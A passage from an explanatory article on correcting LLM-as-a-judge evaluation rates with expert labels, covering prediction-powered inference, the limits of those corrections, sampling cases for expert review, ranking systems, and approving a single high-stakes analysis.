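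A judge that agrees with experts more often can save even fewer expert labels. Suppose 90 of every 100 analyses are valid, and the judge wrongly rejects 5 of those and wrongly passes 5 of the 10 invalid ones. It agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts' is only 0.44, so each expert label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth at most 1.25 expert labels used alone.

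Dorner and colleagues also prove that the multiplier can't exceed 2 if the judge agrees with experts no more often than the evaluated system is right. That condition holds in the 90% example but not in the main one, where the judge agrees with experts 78% of the time and 58% of the analyses are valid. The limit matters most for new systems whose work may be better than the judge's own.

In the researchers' tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the highest possible multiplier for yes-or-no verdicts was below 2 except when a leading model of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Better judges can save more expert labeling on suitable tasks. GPT-5 matched 89.3% of the human labels in the Open Proof Corpus, where 36% of the proofs it judged were correct. If it accepted wrong proofs as often as it rejected correct ones, its correlation with the labels would be about 0.77,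 and each expert label could be worth up to 2.4 labels. For each label to be worth ten, the correlation would have to be 0.95.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that the expert sample represents the whole set. Suppose the experts score only short memos, on which the judge is just 4 points too generous. The corrected rate would be 66%, and its confidence interval could easily exclude the true 58%. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), a guide to these methods, warns that researchers largely can't test this assumption from the data. They have to make sure it holds when they choose the sample, ideally by sampling at random.

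Researchers also need to keep the labels they use for the correction separate from those they use to tune the judge. Otherwise the judge will look more accurate on the sample than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

When the expert sample is very small, a weak judge can add more noise than information. For normally distributed scores, Song and colleagues cite a threshold of 1 ÷ √(n − 2) that the correlation must exceed, where n is the number of expert labels. With 10 labels the threshold is 0.35, and with 300 it is 0.06.

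An old correction can also fail when the analyses change. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 that copes with some changes. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of valid analyses it passes (159 ÷ 174 = 0.91), and its specificity, which is the share of invalid ones it rejects (75 ÷ 126 = 0.60):

corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

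The table applies both corrections, with the figures from the original 300 labels, to three later batches of analyses.

| Later batch | True rate | Judge's rate | After subtracting 12 points | After the 1978 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58% | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| More analyses are valid | 80% | 81% | 69% | 80% |
| Flaws are harder to spot | 58% | 78% | 66% | 74% |

If more analyses are valid but the judge's error rates on valid and invalid analyses stay the same, the formula recovers the true rate and the simple correction does not. In the last row, the judge rejects only 40% of invalid analyses because their flaws are better hidden. Both corrections give the wrong rate, and the formula is further off because it divides the unexpected error by 0.51, which roughly doubles it. A new AI model that writes more persuasively could cause this change, so anyone grading its work needs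 new expert labels.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that replacing the judge can also change the scores, even when the texts stay the same. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) notes that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it. To detect such changes, an evaluator can have the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of expert-labelled texts. The human standard is also hard to keep fixed. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions that relied on human evaluators, warns that adding newer models becomes impractical once those experts are no longer available.

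Even when every assumption holds, the correction only adjusts the judge's average to match what the experts' average would be. If the experts miss a common kind of bad inference, their rate will be too high, and the corrected rate will be too high by the same amount.

### Which analyses should experts read?

So far the experts have read a random sample, but they could also read the analyses where their verdicts would make the most difference. This table applies the example's error rates to 10,000 analyses. It assumes an expert's verdict costs $30, is always right and replaces the judge's.

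| What experts read | Cost of experts | Invalid analyses passed | Valid analyses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 1,700 | 500 |
| A random 300 | $9,000 | 1,649 | 485 |
| Everything the judge rejects | $90,000 | 1,700 | 0 |
| Everything the judge passes | $210,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Everything | $300,000 | 0 | 0 |

Reading only the analyses the judge rejects suits an appeals process, where the main concern is unfair rejection. It doesn't catch bad analyses that pass. Catching all of those requires reading everything this judge passes, which is 70% of the set.

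A cheaper plan is to send experts only the doubtful cases, such as those on which several judges disagree. If a rule flags 2,000 analyses, expert review costs $60,000. Picking 2,000 at random would catch about 340 of the 1,700 invalid analyses that the judge passes, so the rule is worth using only if it catches considerably more. A rule based on disagreement between one judge's attempts would miss any error that the judge repeats every time. Kimi-K2.5, for example, awarded full marks to a worthless proof in all 16 attempts. Yang and colleagues also found that repeated verdicts from one judge add little when the errors are correlated. The rule therefore needs judges that make different mistakes.

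Experts can also work faster by auditing the judge's reasons instead of grading from scratch, as they did in the *DeepFact* study. But audits miss mistakes that the expert and the judge share, and experts may approve a plausible explanation too readily. A team can measure the second risk by comparing how often experts disagree with the judge when they audit and when they grade unaided.

Random spot checks are good for estimating how common errors are, though they miss many individual errors. If more than 5% of the analyses that passed were invalid, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If experts check 60 and find none invalid, at least 95% of the batch is probably valid by their standard.

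### Estimating a rate

Random checks with the weighted correction are the natural choice for estimating what share of a system's analyses is valid. If experts read only doubtful cases, their results would distort the estimate because those cases are unrepresentative. Dropping those cases can also distort it. Dorner and colleagues point out that letting a judge abstain when unsure introduces a bias if the abstentions are related to how well the system did.

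Researchers can combine the two approaches by sampling doubtful cases more heavily. Suppose a rule flags 2,000 of the 10,000 analyses. Experts could read 200 of those, or 1 in 10, and 100 of the other 8,000, or 1 in 80. Each flagged analysis they read then counts for 10 in the estimate, and each unflagged one counts for 80. Song and colleagues describe corrections for samples of this kind, which work if the researchers know each text's chance of selection and every type of text has some chance of being selected.

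### Ranking systems

A generous judge can still rank systems correctly, provided that it is equally generous to every system. High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee this. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 78% agreement could, in the worst case, overrate one system by 22 points and underrate another by 22, so the ranking would be certain to be right only if the true gap were more than 44 points. Real rankings are also affected. When ten leading models of 2024 were graded on a set of multiple-choice questions using answers from Llama 3 70B, which got 79% of the questions right, the models' order changed considerably.

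Measuring a judge's errors on one system's work and applying the same correction to other systems can be seriously misleading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured judge quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, where 0 means that the verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3 12B. In the biology tests, using a shared correction could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. Corrections based on separate expert labels for each system performed much better in Fiedler's simulations.

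Comparing two systems on separate samples takes many expert labels when their validity rates are close. Suppose 58% of one system's analyses are valid and 63% of another's. Experts would need to label about 1,500 analyses from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or about 1,050 from each with the help of the judge in the example. Having both systems answer the same questions can reduce these numbers.

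Correcting for a known bias, such as a preference for length, needs fewer expert labels but can make the results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested such a correction on a dataset in which the reference ranking itself favoured longer answers. After the correction, the judge found 52% of the top two answers, down from 58%. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges adds an error that using more texts can't reduce, so someone comparing close systems should check whether a different judge ranks them in the same order.

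### Approving one consequential analysis

These corrections adjust the overall rate but not the individual verdicts, so they can't settle whether a particular analysis is valid. In the example, 58% of all analyses are valid, compared with 76% of those the judge passes, so about a quarter of the passed analyses are still invalid. A spot check of 3% of the passed analyses would probably not include the one in question.

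For a decision with serious consequences, at least two experts should read the whole analysis and record their verdicts independently before seeing the judge's. The judge is still useful then as a cheap source of objections, which the experts can test one by one. If the conclusion depends on a calculation or a short chain of rules, someone can also formalise that part and check it with software.

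Three experts who each spend three hours on the incident memo would cost $540 at $60 an hour. The company would have to weigh this cost against the 18 extra incidents per 100,000 requests it would have if it accepted the memo and moved all its traffic to the old system.
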